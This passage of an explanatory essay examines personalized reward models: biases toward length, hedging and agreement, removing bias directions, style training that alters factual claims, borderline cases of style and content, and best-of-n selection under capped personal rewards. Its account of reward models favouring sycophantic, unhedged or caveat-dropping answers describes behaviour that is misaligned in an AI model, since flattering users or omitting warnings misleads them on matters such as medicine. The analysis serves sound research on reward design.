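The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions, where the right answer typically refuses a harmful request and the wrong one fulfils it. In mathematics and code, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Across the whole benchmark, the model identified the right answer 81% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 71% when the styles matched and 56% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A developer who fixed the weight on this correctness score and let users adjust the weight on verbosity would have little protection against calculation errors. These tests date from 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

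Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested more recent reward models and tried to remove their biases directly. They averaged a model's internal representations of answers that have some trait, such as being long, and subtracted the average for answers that lack it. The difference is a direction that represents the trait. They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's representation before the model computed a score.

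In the earlier example, the direction for agreement was (0.6, 0.8). Removing it would stop agreement from raising the woman's reward, but it would also reduce the value of warmth from 2 to 1.28 because the two directions overlap. When traits overlap, a developer can't keep agreement out of factual judgments without also losing some of the user's taste in style.

Fein and colleagues found that removing a direction reduced reward models' biases about length, hedging and an answer's position without making the models noticeably less accurate. They class sycophancy as a more complex bias that is hard to reduce this way. This is awkward for personalization, which should remove the preference for agreement but let users adjust length. But if length has its own direction, a developer could let users adjust that direction and leave everything else to the shared score.

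Scoring style separately also doesn't guarantee that training will leave facts unchanged. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained Llama 2 7B to write in combinations of styles, such as positive and formal or negative and informal. The reward came from classifiers that judged only those styles. The researchers then had the models continue the opening words of Wikipedia articles. The original model wrote that Dwight is a city in Illinois. One trained version also placed it in Illinois, but another placed it in Michigan and two placed it in Iowa.

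The researchers checked a sample of 60 openings by hand. The trained versions changed about 12% of the original model's true claims and 65% of its false ones. Style training seems to change a model's claims most where the model was already guessing.

This is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks. A language model that invents a biography will often invent a different one on a second attempt, and the study didn't measure how often the original model contradicted itself. Sentiment isn't purely style either, since a negative review makes different claims from a positive one. But even a change to 12% of true claims would be serious for an assistant that people consult about medicine, and the reward didn't penalize such changes.

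### Borderline cases

These methods need a rule for which differences count as style, and several common preferences fall on both sides of the line.

| Preference | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Less hedging | "Almost certainly" replaces "I am about 95% sure" | "Will" replaces "may" |
| Fewer caveats | A warning gets shorter | A warning disappears |
| Bluntness | "No" replaces "I'm afraid not" | "There is no evidence for this" becomes "This is false" |
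| Omission | The answer drops an aside or a repetition | The answer drops a reason to act differently |
| Less detail | The same steps take fewer words | A simplified rule gives the wrong result in some cases |

Hedging is especially difficult to handle because reward models already penalize it. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, although the hedged one is less misleading. The agreement term of Mohsin and colleagues also penalizes hedging, because a model under pressure often falls back on saying that both sides have a point. Saying this is a fault when the evidence is clear, but it may be accurate when the evidence is mixed.

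A reasonable rule is to treat the degree of confidence as content and the words that express it as style. A user who dislikes "it is possible that" could get "maybe", but she shouldn't get "yes". Results from Fein and colleagues give this rule some support. After they removed the hedging direction from reward models, the models preferred the direct version of an answer when they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version when they had not.

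For omissions and caveats, the developer can ask whether a missing sentence would have changed what the user does. If a user wants two lines about her cold, the assistant can leave out how viruses reproduce, but it should keep a warning to see a doctor if she has trouble breathing. The answer depends on the person and the situation, so a word count can't replace this test. A language model could compare a short draft with a long one and flag missing warnings, but it would have to judge which of them matter to her.

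Detail and bluntness can usually vary with a user's taste without much risk. But a short, friendly explanation that tells beginners antibiotics kill germs can lead them to think antibiotics work on viruses, a mistake that a more precise explanation would prevent. Bluntness can also improve accuracy, because a plain "no" is harder to misread than a correction softened with sympathy.

### Who sets the limits

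In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and several of her PRISM colleagues proposed limits on personalization. National and international rules would restrict what any assistant may do, the organization that provides an assistant could add its own restrictions, and users could tailor the assistant within both. The proposal covers who sets the limits, which a cap or a restricted set of features could then enforce.

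Accuracy on checkable questions belongs most naturally among the provider's restrictions. The woman could choose the tone, length and format, but nothing she chose would raise her cap. She probably doesn't know that her choices between answers train a reward model, so she hasn't agreed to less accurate medical advice. Other people may also be harmed, since unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread.

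One objection to using a shared score for factual accuracy is that the provider then decides which claims are settled, and its errors reach every user and no one can correct them. This is a good reason to apply strict limits only where reliable sources agree and to leave questions of value to the user, but a weaker reason to let one user's clicks decide factual questions such as those in pharmacology.

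The DeepMind researchers argue that the underlying language model acts as a safeguard. This could work in best-of-n, for example, where the personal reward can choose only among answers that the assistant would have written anyway.

When a reward model overrates drafts that endorse an error, the underlying model protects users only if it rarely writes such drafts. If one draft in 10,000 endorses the error and the reward model always picks it, a user who gets the best of 40 drafts will see the error 0.4% of the time. If 2% of drafts endorse it, the user will see it 55% of the time. The underlying model is therefore a good safeguard against errors about well-known facts, which are rare in its drafts, but a poor one against dropped caveats, excessive praise and one-sided advice, which appear in a good share of ordinary drafts.

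To show how much influence selection can have, the same researchers had two Gemma 2 models each write 20 answers to every test prompt. A reward model adapted to a simulated user's 30 choices then picked from up to 40 drafts. Its picks beat those of an ordinary reward model, and did so more often as the number of drafts grew. A personalized reward is meant to do this, but the user's taste was the only measure of success, so the win rate would have risen in the same way if that taste had been for agreement.

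When the personal term is capped between −B and B, adding drafts can make a correct answer more or less likely, depending on the shared score. Suppose the assistant answers a hard question correctly in only 20% of its drafts, and the shared score ranks every correct draft above every false one by more than 2B. The personal term then can't make a false draft win, so the user gets a correct answer whenever at least one draft is correct. That happens 97% of the time with 16 drafts, compared with 20% with one. If the shared score instead ranks the false drafts higher by the same margin, the user gets a false answer almost every time with 16 drafts.
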